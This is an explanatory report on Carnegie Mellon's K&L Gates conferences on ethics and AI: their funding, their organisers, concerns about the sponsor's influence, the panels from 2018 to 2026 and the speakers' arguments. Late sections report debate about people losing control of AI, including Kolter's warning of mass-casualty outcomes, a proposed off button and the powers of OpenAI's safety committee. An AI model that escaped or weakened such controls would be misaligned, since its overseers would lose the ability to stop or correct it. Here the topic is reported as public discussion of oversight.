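# The K&amp;L Gates Conferences on Ethics and AI at Carnegie Mellon University

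## Who pays for the conference and how it is organised

K&L Gates, a Pittsburgh law firm, funds the K&L Gates Conference on Ethics and AI, a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The firm had about 2,000 lawyers on five continents when it made its gift. Researchers, company executives, government officials and local people come to discuss how artificial intelligence affects society and who should set limits on it. The first conference took place in April 2018, and others followed in June 2023 and March 2025. The same organisers scheduled a one-day conference on AI in medicine for 5 November 2026.

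### The 2016 gift

K&L Gates gave Carnegie Mellon $10 million in November 2016. According to the university's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), most of the money was for research and teaching on the ethical and policy questions that AI and other computing technologies raise. That part is the K&L Gates Endowment for Ethics and Computational Technologies, a permanent fund. The university invests the capital and spends the returns, so the 2016 gift can still pay for a meeting ten years later.

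The endowment pays for two professorships (one senior, one junior), three fellowships for doctoral students and an international conference every two years. The rest of the gift went to undergraduates through a scholarship fund and a yearly prize for the graduating student who has best inspired classmates to love learning. The prize is worth $5,000, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees*. The cost of a conference can't be worked out from the announcement, which has no breakdown of the $10 million by use.

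The conference was meant to let researchers share new work, give academics and policymakers a forum on critical issues, and inform the public.

Aupperlee reported in *K&L Gates gives $10M to CMU to study ethics of AI* that the gift was the largest K&L Gates had ever made and, by the firm's own account, the largest any law firm had made to a college or university. Markoff (2016) noted in the *New York Times* that the White House had held workshops on AI that year and that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had just formed a partnership to write ethical guidelines. Subra Suresh, then the university's president, told Markoff that the technology was "far ahead of society's ability to restrain it". Peter Kalis, the firm's chairman, thought that setting ethical limits on AI would take the best thinking of many disciplines together.

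In 2016, people worried mostly about predictive AI, which estimates an outcome or sorts cases, for example by giving a hospital patient a risk score. Generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or code on request, reached the general public later through services such as ChatGPT, and it was the whole subject of the 2025 meeting. AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company rules and oversight bodies that control how people build and use AI. The 2025 organisers saw work to do at the international, national, local and organisational levels (Carnegie Mellon University, *Generative AI*, 2025). One of the national bodies in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk and had a speaker at both the 2023 and 2025 meetings.

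### The calendar, planned and actual

Before the first conference, Carnegie Mellon University said in *CMU To Host Conference on Ethics and AI* (2018) that it would hold one every two years, alternating between Pittsburgh and "other global cities". It repeated the plan a month after the event in *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Simmons and Mattera, 2018).

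The conferences have departed from the original plan in both timing and location. A two-year cycle would have brought meetings in 2020 and 2022, but the second conference came in June 2023, five years and two months after the first. The gaps since then have been about 21 and 20 months, close to the planned two years. Every meeting has had a venue at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh.

Carnegie Mellon University's history of the series, *Events & Community Engagement*, does not explain the long gap. It says that in the meantime the endowment paid for online talks for a general audience in 2020 and 2021, and for a 2022 scheme in which students worked with communities around Pittsburgh to build their understanding of technology that mattered to them.

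Some of the online events were very unlike an academic conference. In July 2021 a linguistics student played *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about humanoid androids, live on Twitch while a robotics student commented on the ethical questions it raised. That November, the university joined City of Asylum, a Pittsburgh arts organisation, for a panel on AI and creativity, and an Indonesian student computing conference for a lecture on mental health and online life (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021). In December the endowment was a partner in a university summit on careers in responsible technology. These events served the public-education purpose set out in 2016 quite well, but they were less of a forum for policymakers.

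Some of the money has also been spent outside Pittsburgh. The K&L Gates Initiative, the Carnegie Mellon programme that the endowment supports, co-organised a meeting on evaluating generative AI at Georgetown University's law school in Washington in April 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Convenes Experts in Evaluating Generative AI*. A meeting on clinical trials followed a year later in Cambridge, England. Carnegie Mellon lists both separately from the K&L Gates conferences, so they don't count as the conferences planned for elsewhere.

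It is less clear whether the November 2026 meeting belongs to the series. The K&L Gates Initiative is the host, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* calls the meeting a full-day conference and never uses the series name. The meeting's separate title is little evidence either way, because the 2025 meeting also had one (*Generative AI: Ethics and Governance*) and the university lists it as the 2025 K&L Gates Conference on Ethics and AI. The January 2026 version of that list was too early to include the November meeting. On 23 November the initiative's home page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies*, still invited people to register for the November meeting.

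### How a meeting runs

The two-day format changed little between 2018 and 2025. The first two conferences opened at 2 p.m. and ended in the middle of the next day, according to the provisional timetables in Carnegie Mellon University's *Schedule of Events* (2018) and *Schedule of Events* (2023).

A senior officer of the university and someone from the law firm make the opening remarks. In 2023 three professors then spent half an hour discussing the conference's past, present and future. In 2018 and 2023 the keynote was the K&L Gates Distinguished Lecture, given late on the first afternoon. In 2023 it was followed by an on-stage interview with the university's president, Farnam Jahanian. The 2025 programme had two keynote speakers, one each day before the panels began, and no Distinguished Lecture under that name.

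Panels fill most of the remaining time. Every conference has had four, usually with three to five speakers each, and in the first two years they lasted one to two hours. Each panel in 2023 and 2025 had a moderator, but the 2018 timetable doesn't list any. The 2026 conference was planned for a single day, from 9 a.m. to 5:30 p.m., still with the keynote and four moderated sessions.

The K&L Gates fellows, the doctoral students whom the endowment supports, also give short talks. Four spoke in 2018, including Abigail Marsh, who studied the conflict between monitoring teenagers online for their safety and respecting their privacy. The 2023 programme listed eleven, speaking over lunch. Carnegie Mellon University's *New K&L Gates Presidential Fellows To Further Research on Responsible AI* (2023) gives eleven as the total since 2016, but the true figure was at least fifteen, because none of the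 four speakers from 2018 is among the eleven names. Fellows spoke again in 2025. Their number has kept growing, and the newest group, listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Three Carnegie Mellon Students Named the 2025-2026 K&L Gates Initiative Presidential Fellows* (2025), includes a business student who studies how employees' moral awareness affects their use of AI.

Carnegie Mellon University put recordings of the 2018, 2023 and 2025 sessions online. In its *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* (2025), it also promised, for the first time, a written summary of the discussions on the initiative's website. There is no sign that the summary ever appeared, so anyone who wants the speakers' arguments in detail has to watch the recordings. In July 2026 the conference's web page had the recordings, most with a one-sentence description, and nothing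 longer. In late November the initiative's home page advertised new publications from the Cambridge meeting on clinical trials, but none from the 2025 conference.

### The faculty in charge

David Danks, then head of the philosophy department, and Illah Nourbakhsh, a professor of robotics, co-chaired the 2018 conference. Nourbakhsh co-chaired the 2023 conference with Rayid Ghani, who works on machine learning and public policy. By 2025 the leaders were Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist who studies fairness and accountability in machine learning, and Alex John London, a philosopher known for work on medical research ethics. Danks, who had moved to the University of California, San Diego, returned that year as a panellist.

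The holders of the two professorships that the gift created have mostly led the conferences. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced the first holders a few days before the 2018 conference and honoured them there. Nourbakhsh received the senior chair, and Molly Wright Steenson, a design scholar who had written a history of AI's influence on architecture, received the junior one. London and Heidari succeeded them, and the university marked the change with a ceremony on 1 November 2023. Both still held the chairs in November 2026.

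### The law firm's part, and the worry about influence

Someone from K&L Gates spoke at every conference from 2018 to 2025. James Segerdahl, the firm's global managing partner, gave opening remarks in 2018, and David Lehman, a partner, did so in 2023 and 2025. Carolyn Austin, its director of practice innovation, spoke at the start of the second day in 2025 about lawyers' duties when they use generative AI. Mike Doyle, a former Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania who now advises on government affairs at the firm, has had the most substantial role. He was a panellist on AI governance in 2023 and moderated the panel on government policy in 2025. Nobody from K&L Gates is on the speaker list for 2026.

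The gift drew suspicion as early as 2016, when Tim Hinchliffe, the editor of The Sociable, argued in its article *Lawyers 'give' Carnegie Mellon $10M for Artificial Intelligence ethics research* that K&L Gates seemed to expect influence over policy in return for its money. He cited the planned conference, with its forum for academics and policymakers, as evidence. He also wondered whether the firm hoped to become the legal authority on AI, and compared the gift to other efforts to settle AI policy in private and tell the public afterwards.

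People could register to attend, the recordings are online, and the 2025 audience included a campaigner in a "Pause AI" polo shirt, so the charge of secrecy has not held up. Robinsonjohnson (2025) interviewed the campaigner for the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* in *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI on government*.

The firm's influence is harder to judge, and Hinchliffe missed the best reason to worry about it, which is the firm's long relationship with the university. K&L Gates had advised Carnegie Mellon for decades, and its chairman emeritus, Charles Queenan, once chaired the university's board of trustees, as Aupperlee reported. Earlier in 2016 the university had won a $750 million settlement in a patent case that brought K&L Gates $210 million in fees, according to Rubino (2016), in *One Biglaw Firm Wants To Be Ready For Our New Robot Overlords*. That is 21 times the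 size of the gift. But a law firm with a client like that has at least as much reason to please the university as to steer it.

Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Gift Acceptance, Counting and Reporting Policy* (2016), donors can choose the purpose of a gift but have no direct control over its use, and they cannot decide who gets a professorship or a fellowship. The university also turns down gifts that would compromise academic freedom. There is evidence that it follows the rule on fellowships. Ten faculty members, with London and Heidari as chairs, took part in choosing the fellows named in Carnegie Mellon University's *2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship Recipients Announced* (2025), and nobody from the firm was on the committee.

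There is less evidence about how the conference programme is set. Carnegie Mellon professors have led every meeting, but neither they nor the firm have described how the subjects and speakers are chosen, or whether K&L Gates sees the programme before it is final. On its events page for the 2023 meeting, K&L Gates (2023) claimed a role beyond funding, writing that it and the university "collaborate to host" the conference. The gift agreement could settle whether the firm has a say in the programme, since such agreements can contain obligations beyond the purpose of the money, but the two parties' announcements do not give its terms.

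Doyle's 2025 panel comes closest to what Hinchliffe feared. A moderator has considerable influence over what a panel discusses, and here a law firm's government affairs adviser was questioning a NIST official and a Senate policy adviser about AI rules. But the panel had an audience and was filmed, and it included Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. There is no evidence that any rule or bill changed as a result. The conference clearly gives the firm access to policymakers, which benefits a business that advises clients on government, but much less than influence over policy would.

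## The sessions and speakers from 2018 to 2026

Each conference programme is narrower than the last, from AI and robotics of every kind in 2018 to medicine alone in 2026. The 2018 and 2023 timetables were provisional, so a few speakers may have dropped out or joined late. All four panels planned for 2018 appear in the list of recordings that Carnegie Mellon put online.

### 2018: AI and robotics in general

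Before the first conference, its co-chair David Danks complained that AI and robots often came into use with too little public discussion of their effects. Carnegie Mellon University reported that he wanted experts from many fields to discuss them together, and judging by the speaker list, this mostly happened.

The opening panel was about equity, which Carnegie Mellon University divided into two questions: whether everyone can access a new technology, and whether it affects everyone equally. The answers can differ, because a patient who never uses a hospital's AI system may still get worse care as a result of its risk scores. Rasu Shrestha, chief innovation officer of the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC, was on the panel with Natasha Singer of the *New York Times* and Osonde Osoba, a machine learning researcher at the policy research organisation RAND.

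The panel on trust discussed how technology changes people's confidence in machines and in one another. Three of its four members were computer scientists. They included Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied robots that work alongside people, and Manuela Veloso, then head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, who built robots that could explain what they were doing and ask people for help. The fourth panellist, Kerstin Vignard, came from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

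The session on policy and governance was the longest, at two hours. The organisers started from the premise that many AI and robotic systems may fall outside existing regulation, and asked how institutions could shape the technology or adapt to it. The four panellists, none of whom worked for a regulator or a legislature, were Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon; Solon Barocas of Cornell, who studied how machine learning affects people's chances in life; Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum; and Tom Simonite of the magazine *Wired*.

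The last panel, on agency and empowerment, was the shortest at 70 minutes and probably had the most to cover. Its members were to discuss how technology gives people more control over their lives but also takes it away by disrupting their jobs, and how machines were "beginning to exhibit their own agency". Jeffrey Sachs, the Columbia economist, was there to discuss at least the first two subjects. Wendell Wallach of Yale had written a book on how to keep technology from slipping beyond human control.

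Ten of the 17 listed panellists worked for universities, four of them for Carnegie Mellon. Two were journalists. Three came from RAND, the UN disarmament institute and the World Economic Forum, which work on policy but don't make it. The other two were Shrestha, from the hospital system, and Michael Skirpan, from Probable Models, a company he had co-founded.

Simmons and Mattera wrote afterwards that leaders from industry, academia, government and the media had gathered for the event. But no panelist worked for a national, state or city administration, and few came from industry, though Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research laboratories, gave the Distinguished Lecture. He had worked on AI systems for health care and transport.

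### 2023: generative AI arrives, and so does Pittsburgh

When the conference met in June 2023, ChatGPT had been public for about seven months, and one of the four panels was about it. Most of the speakers now lived or worked around Pittsburgh.

The first panel returned to the governance question and asked more specifically which regulations and certification schemes could guide the design and use of AI. In certification, an independent body checks a product against a standard before people rely on it. Mike Doyle, the former congressman who works for K&L Gates, was on the panel with Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar at Carnegie Mellon. The third member was Reva Schwartz, who led work on AI bias at NIST, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates Distinguished Lecture in Ethics and Computational Technologies*. Unlike the 2018 panel, this one included a serving government employee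 and someone who had voted on federal laws.

The generative AI panel was to discuss the moral dilemmas facing anyone who uses the technology. The organisers described generative AI a little like an advertisement would, as "undoubtedly revolutionizing nearly every digital arena" from marketing to art (Carnegie Mellon University). The speakers were an unusual group for the subject. Edith Abeyta is an artist, Jennifer Keating teaches English at the University of Pittsburgh, Jim McCann is a roboticist and Scott Wolovich runs a non-profit called New Sun Rising. They were better suited to questions about creative work and teaching than to questions about how the systems are built, since none of them worked for a company that built one.

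The next session was an hour of community views, the only one of its kind in the series. Skirpan returned, this time as a Carnegie Mellon teacher and the executive director of Community Forge, a local community organisation. He asked four people what they hoped for and feared from AI, where it might help or harm their communities, and what developers should build first to help marginalised people. The four were Amil Cook, who ran Community Forge's technology programmes; Bonnie Fan, a community researcher; Phahsa Ras, co-founder of the venture UMi; and LaTrenda Sherrill, who had founded a consultancy.

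The session partly answered Danks's 2018 complaint by including people who live with AI as well as people who study or sell it. But it was the shortest panel that year, and one of the four guests worked for the moderator's organisation. An hour with four people can raise concerns that researchers have missed, but it can't show how common those concerns are across a city.

The last panel returned to equity, this time in health care. It asked how computing could help people who get worse care than others, and how data could improve health policy. The planned topics ranged from organ exchange programmes to public health during COVID. The Jewish Healthcare Foundation's *Karen Wolk Feinstein Moderates Panel at CMU-K&L Gates Conference* reports that the panel also discussed digital twins, which are computer models of a patient or an organ on which doctors could try out a treatment, and how Carnegie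 Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh could work together more closely. Feinstein, the foundation's president, moderated, and all three panellists were medical or health informatics researchers at the University of Pittsburgh.

The 2023 panels had 14 members, not counting moderators. Six were academics, all from the two Pittsburgh universities, whereas six of the ten academics in 2018 had come from elsewhere. Journalists and international organisations were represented in 2018 but not in 2023.

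Veloso gave the Distinguished Lecture. Three months after she spoke on the 2018 trust panel, she left to start an AI research group at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The group had since grown to nearly 40 researchers, and Carnegie Mellon University said its aims included stopping financial crime and sharing data safely. Her career made her a natural choice for a conference about AI's move from laboratories into business, and she had also spent close to three decades on the university's faculty.

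### 2025: generative AI and the layers of governance

The March 2025 conference had four panels, all on generative AI, with four people on each, counting moderators. Nine of the 16 people worked for universities, seven of them for Carnegie Mellon.

The speakers on the first panel discussed what generative AI adds to the ethical problems of predictive AI. A hospital can check a predictive model's risk score against what later happened to the patient, but there is no single right answer against which to check a generated essay or picture. Danks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon and the moderator, Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University, all held posts at least partly in philosophy. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, was the only speaker from a company.

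The other three panels were about governance, and Carnegie Mellon described its four levels, from international to organisational, as layers. For example, a hospital that uses AI to write up patients' notes might have its own rules on when doctors must check them, a city or county might set conditions for its public clinics, federal law covers patients' privacy, and countries can agree on common technical standards. One layer might fill a gap in another. The layers can also conflict, or the people responsible for each can leave a problem to the others.

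Two of the layers had their own panels. Doyle's panel on government policy covered the national layer. His guests were Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Max Katz, who advised Senator Martin Heinrich. Another panel covered the organisational layer, discussing how the big AI companies govern themselves and whether their internal arrangements match what governments and international bodies require.

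That company panel had surprisingly few people from companies. Cranor moderated, and the speakers were Trevor Hughes, who heads an international association of privacy professionals, and two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Carol Smith and Zico Kolter. Kolter was the link to industry. NEXTpittsburgh reported that he also chaired the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His entry in the conference's speaker list gives only his university job, so a reader of the programme would have taken him for an outside observer of AI companies.

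No panel covered the international layer, but several speakers knew it well. Dunietz's job at NIST included international work, and Natasha Crampton, a keynote speaker, served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. The local layer got almost no coverage, and no city or county official spoke. Doyle belonged to a Pittsburgh "AI Strike Team", but its stated goal was to make the city the centre of the world's AI economy rather than to set rules for AI. The 2023 community panel would have fitted here, but nothing replaced it.

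The fourth panel looked across the layers at the effects of generative AI on education, employment, medicine and the environment. It had experts on the first three. Marsha Lovett led teaching innovation at Carnegie Mellon, and Shiv Rao, a cardiologist, had founded the medical AI company Abridge. Sarah Fox had studied how the hotel and transport industries first responded to AI, according to Robinsonjohnson. Nobody on the panel had a post connected with the environment.

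Both keynote speakers came from business but also had experience of public policy. DJ Patil, a venture capitalist, had been the first chief data scientist of the United States, under President Obama. Crampton was Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer and ran the office that sets the company's own rules on AI. She was therefore better placed to explain the organisational layer than anyone on the company panel, except perhaps Kolter. Horvitz had given a keynote in 2018, so Microsoft had a keynote speaker at two of the first three conferences.

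### 2026: medicine only

The organisers introduced the November 2026 meeting with more doubt about the technology than before. They wrote that enthusiasm for AI in medicine had led to inflated expectations, and that people had begun to question the quality and real-world relevance of the research. In earlier programmes, the organisers had mostly assumed that AI worked and asked how it would affect people. This time they asked the speakers to establish where AI had delivered value in health care and where it had fallen short.

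The keynote speaker was John Halamka, an emergency doctor and president of Mayo Clinic Platform, which brings together hospitals, owners of medical data and developers of digital tools. The programme also included four sessions, with nine speakers on the list that Carnegie Mellon University still had online ten days after the conference date.

The first session covered the special difficulties of developing AI for health care. Hana El-Samad runs the computing institute at Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing and disease. Her teams test AI predictions in laboratory experiments. Kadija Ferryman, an anthropologist at Johns Hopkins, studies race in medical technology, including the practice of adjusting clinical results for the patient's race. These adjustments can carry over into AI systems trained on old records.

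The second session, on benefit and harm, featured the philosopher Matthew Liao of New York University, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan, and Brad Malin of Vanderbilt, who works on how to share medical data while protecting patients' privacy. Malin had earlier helped the US health department write guidance on removing identifying information from patients' records.

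The third session, "Making AI That Works for Everyone", was about equity. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, builds collections of medical images from varied groups of patients and tests AI systems for bias. Sharona Hoffman, a professor of health law at Case Western Reserve University, has written a book on the law of electronic health records. A hospital needs someone like Gichoya to find out whether a system works badly for some patients, and a lawyer to explain what those patients can do about it.

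For the last session, on responsibility and accountability, the organisers chose Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, editor in chief of the medical journal *JAMA*, and Megan Palmer, an adviser at ARPA-H, the US agency that funds ambitious health research. Journal editors and funders help decide which studies get published and which get money, so they have influence long before a product reaches a hospital. The choice fits the organisers' worry about poor research. But no speaker came from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, or from a patients' group.

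All four session moderators worked at Carnegie Mellon, but neither Halamka nor any of the nine speakers did. Hosts and guests were much more clearly divided than in 2025. The list shows who was due to appear. The initiative's home page had no report of the day by 23 November, so there is no confirmation that everyone appeared, or of what they discussed.

### How the agenda changed

The conference titles suggest a move from ethics to governance, which the sessions only partly support. The 2018 meeting was a conference on ethics and AI, and by 2025 the title included "governance".

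| Year | Subject | Panels on policy or governance | Session on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI and robotics | 1 of 4 | Access and impact |
| 2023 | AI, with one panel on generative AI | 1 of 4 | Health equity |
| 2025 | Generative AI | 3 of 4 | None |
| 2026 | AI in medicine | None by name; accountability is the closest | "Making AI That Works for Everyone" |

Governance has been a subject since the first conference in 2018, when it took up nearly a third of panel time, slightly more than in 2023. It was the main subject in 2025, but medicine replaced it at the next conference, so the 2025 focus on governance does not look like a trend. Equity was a subject in three of the four years. Medicine has been a subject every year. Shrestha spoke on it in 2018, a panel covered health equity in 2023, and Rao spoke on it in 2025.

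The narrowing is much clearer. The conference went from AI in general to one kind of AI and then to one field that uses it. Robots were prominent in 2018 but had no session in 2025 or 2026, though the university is well known for building them. The change of leaders probably explains much of this. Robots and community groups featured under Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist who also directs a centre for shared prosperity. The 2026 subject is much closer to Alex John London's work on medical ethics.

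A narrower subject gives speakers a better chance of getting to the details. A radiologist and a health lawyer discussing biased systems can go further into their subject than four panels covering all of AI. But each meeting starts afresh. The 2018 speakers left open the question of what automation does to people's control over their working lives, for example, and the conferences didn't return to it until 2025, in part of one panel.

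Few speakers have returned to follow up such questions. Only five people outside the organisers' regular team have appeared at two conferences: Veloso, Cranor, Skirpan, Doyle and, if co-chairing in 2018 counts, Danks. Doyle works for the sponsor, and the other four worked for Carnegie Mellon at the time of at least one of their appearances.

Some kinds of speaker have appeared at only one conference: journalists in 2018, an artist and community leaders in 2023, and a legislator's adviser in 2025. No listed speaker has come from a trade union, although jobs were on the agenda in 2018 and 2025.

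No listed session has been devoted to loss of human control over AI, the possibility that people could no longer stop or correct the systems they had built. The 2018 panel on agency came closest. It included Wallach and referred briefly to machines with agency of their own, but it also had to cover work and personal empowerment in 70 minutes. The omission was easier to understand then than in 2025, when the whole conference was about the kind of AI that OpenAI sells and the organisers had invited Kolter, the head of OpenAI's safety committee. Kolter raised the subject himself on the panel about how companies govern their AI, while the other speakers were discussing deepfakes and other present harms.

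## What the speakers argued

Most accounts of the speakers' arguments come from 2025, when two Pittsburgh news outlets and the university covered the conference. Reports from 2018 describe Eric Horvitz's lecture and the policy panel, and those from 2023 give little more than a list of the health panel's topics. Reporters usually quoted a sentence or two from each speaker, so their reports often give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

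### A duty to use AI

Horvitz told the 2018 audience that there was "an ethical imperative to apply AI" to save lives and make them better, as Simmons and Mattera reported. He drew on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI at Carnegie Mellon whose work Horvitz had come across as an undergraduate. Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, as when a buyer takes the first house that meets her needs. Horvitz paired the term with Simon's view that a professional's job is to improve existing situations, not to discover the laws of the universe. In medicine, this implies that a hospital shouldn't wait for a flawless system if an imperfect one would already save patients.

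Horvitz began his career in medicine. Trevor Borsh, a business student who attended, wrote in an account published by Chatham University that Horvitz had seen many deaths from medical error and had used AI to prevent some. Horvitz thought people mainly feared that machines would replace them, and answered that the aim was to support human work and reduce mistakes. He also wanted federal policymakers and the public to understand the technology better.

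It is hard to decide what counts as good enough. Someone has to compare the deaths a system prevents with those it causes, and Simon's term doesn't set the threshold. One of Horvitz's stories illustrates the problem. He wondered whether his Tesla could recognise the orange barrels on a highway, so he headed for some with the automatic steering on, came too close to hitting them and took back control. He could do that because he was watching for the failure. A patient whose doctor relies on a faulty risk score has no similar way to step in. Borsh took the story as a reason for the public to learn more about AI, but it is at least as good a reason to test the systems before selling them.

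In February 2026 Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, called for AI governance and argued that people would not understand AI's full effects on society for decades, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). That delay does little to weaken his medical argument, since a hospital can count its errors before and after it adopts a system, but it makes a duty to use AI everywhere else harder to defend.

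The topics that the Jewish Healthcare Foundation listed for the 2023 health panel were cooperation between local institutions and what computing could add to health care and health policy. There is no report that anyone on the panel raised the obvious objection that a system trained on the records of people who got too little care may learn to treat that level of care as normal.

### Release before verification

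The sharpest reported dispute of the series was between Zico Kolter and Carol J. Smith, late on the first day in 2025, during the panel on how AI companies govern themselves. Kolter ran Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and sat on OpenAI's board. Smith is a researcher at the university's Software Engineering Institute who studies how people work with machines.

Smith compared the release of AI to letting unregulated microwaves into people's kitchens, Robinsonjohnson reported. Buyers can't see whether an oven leaks radiation, so they rely on someone else to test it. Kolter objected to the claim that AI systems weren't ready for general use because nobody could validate or verify them. He felt this claim "does a great disservice to us". Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Both are very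 hard with a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, because nobody can write down in advance what every good answer is.

Kolter gave his fullest reported account of the benefits in an interview after the panel, when he told NEXTpittsburgh to imagine an almost unlimited number of scientists working on the hardest problems. If AI can provide that, every delay postpones discoveries, which is close to what Horvitz had argued in 2018. Smith also wanted the benefits and hoped AI would cure cancer, but she worried that it could make already risky situations riskier.

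A third panellist, presumably the privacy specialist Trevor Hughes, asked how anyone could keep a foot on the gas without knowing where the road was heading. Other guests at the conference argued more optimistically that people would never have trusted cars at today's speeds without brakes, and that safety work could likewise let AI develop faster. But a carmaker can measure a car's stopping distance on a test track before selling it, and Kolter didn't think the public should have to wait for that kind of check. The comparison therefore supports Smith's position more than Kolter's.

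Smith suggested a simple safeguard, an off button. It would stop a chatbot that gives bad advice, provided somebody notices. It would be less useful for a system that a hospital depended on, because turning the system off could also harm patients.

The panel also discussed why anyone should trust OpenAI with such powerful technology. One answer, apparently Kolter's, was that someone else would build it if OpenAI didn't, which seemed to annoy Smith. Nobody clearly said who that would be, though speakers that day hinted at China and at Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company. The argument has some force if the rivals are close behind and less careful. But it gives OpenAI a reason to build the technology without showing that OpenAI can be trusted with it, and any competitor could give the same answer.

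A better answer would have been that someone can stop the company. Kolter leads a four-person committee that can halt an OpenAI release it finds unsafe, according to The Star's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025). He declined to tell Robinsonjohnson whether he had held back any particular project, so outsiders couldn't judge how willing the committee was to use its power. SecurityWeek reported that when OpenAI restructured later in 2025, it gave Kolter a seat on the board of the nonprofit that controls the business, but only let him observe meetings of the business's own board.

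Kolter took the dangers seriously. After he talked about biological warfare, someone asked for his "probability of doom", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. "It's very hard to kill everyone," he replied, to nervous laughter. But he thought that if people lost control of AI, there was a very high chance of a disaster that could kill large numbers of people, comparable to an entire country losing power with no way to restore it. There is no report of how likely he thought people were to lose control.

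It is strange to hear this from Kolter, the panellist who least wanted to wait, but perhaps that is partly because he and Smith had different systems in mind. Kolter defended using today's systems and feared those a few years away, while Smith was concerned with the tools people already had and found talk of a science-fiction future frustrating. Even so, a company that gets used to releasing systems it can't verify may find it hard to stop when more dangerous ones arrive.

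Terry Faber, the 24-year-old campaigner in the "Pause AI" shirt, wanted companies to slow down and said he was losing sleep over how AI was being developed. He belonged to a loose network of about 2,700 people. Smith praised his commitment and said she didn't envy his generation, but opposed a pause because it "gives a lead to the organizations that have all the resources".

Whether Smith was right depends on the kind of pause. If it were voluntary, careful organisations would stop and the others would gain on them. A binding limit on the largest training runs would instead restrain the richest organisations, since only they can afford those runs, although they would still have their staff and computers when the limit ended. Smith's reply was also quite close to the "somebody else will" argument that had annoyed her on stage.

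Kolter's sense of urgency came from a forecast of when an AI system would be able to do a colleague's whole workload. When he asked the audience, about a third raised their hands for 2030 and roughly another third for 2040, while a couple of people thought it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. He said everyone at OpenAI would have chosen 2030, and some might have said the next year. In Carnegie Mellon's version of his remarks, the systems to worry about were those that could "replace what a person could do over a year".

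He said afterwards that the vast majority of the audience expected this within 15 years and that "we're not acting like it". Two-thirds is not a vast majority, and no one can learn from a show of hands when the technology will arrive. But he was probably right that people who expect something so disruptive by 2040 should be preparing for it.

The forecast looked more plausible by November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AI agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year around the middle of 2028. But a colleague's job also takes judgment, and when AI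 models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Who should govern

The 2018 policy panel expected rules to come late. Lorrie Cranor, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the most likely trigger for serious regulation was "that somebody dies", and said self-driving cars were already starting to provide examples, GeekWire reported. Kay Firth-Butterfield warned that by the time legislators acted, the horse would be "four or five fields down the lane". She proposed a regulator that would work with businesses as they developed a technology and then certify the result. This could save time, but a regulator that had helped to create a product might be reluctant to refuse certification.

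A certifier also needs access to what it is certifying. Amandeep Gill, an Indian ambassador who was chairing talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that week, told the audience by audio link that nobody would let international inspectors examine their code, because most of the work was commercial and companies treated their code as private property. He suggested two more modest steps, monitoring the frontier of AI research and giving governments a place to exchange information about regulation. These would help governments see a problem coming, but he admitted that governments were not yet ready for stronger international action.

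In 2025 DJ Patil, the former US chief data scientist, was more worried about money. He saw a disconnect over who would pay for working out AI policy, and feared an unfunded mandate, in which a law creates a duty but provides no money to carry it out, so nothing happens. Musk was then cutting the federal workforce, and Patil won applause for saying that any change to government needed "absolutely zero tolerance for cruelty". He said civil servants had deep expertise, and that using it was a way to get things done. This point was practical as well as moral, since an agency that has lost its experts will struggle with a new duty even if it has the money.

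Patil used two patients to explain why privacy rules are difficult. One had cancer and found a supportive community on Facebook by sharing private medical details, which may have helped save the patient's life. The other suffered when the site exposed personal information without consent. A ban on sharing would protect the second patient but deprive the first of that community. A consent rule might help both, but only if people understand what they are agreeing to.

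Michael Feffer, a doctoral student in the audience, appreciated Patil's perspective but wished the talk had more substance. The complaint seems fair. Patil described the problems well, but there is no report that he proposed a particular rule or said where the money should come from.

Speakers also discussed who should take part in these decisions. A NIST representative favored including as many people as possible, and Patil called for diversity through humility and learning. Faber doubted that Musk and OpenAI's leaders would listen to all of them.

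Natasha Crampton explained that Microsoft gives a use of AI more oversight the more it threatens someone's life or liberty, and that the company also counts harm to society as a risk. Writing a party invitation therefore gets less oversight than making a medical diagnosis. But Crampton also pointed out that AI was "a constellation of technologies", that its abilities sometimes grew unexpectedly, and that systems were starting to act without a person approving every step. Setting the right oversight for each use is hard if a system can do things its owner didn't plan for.

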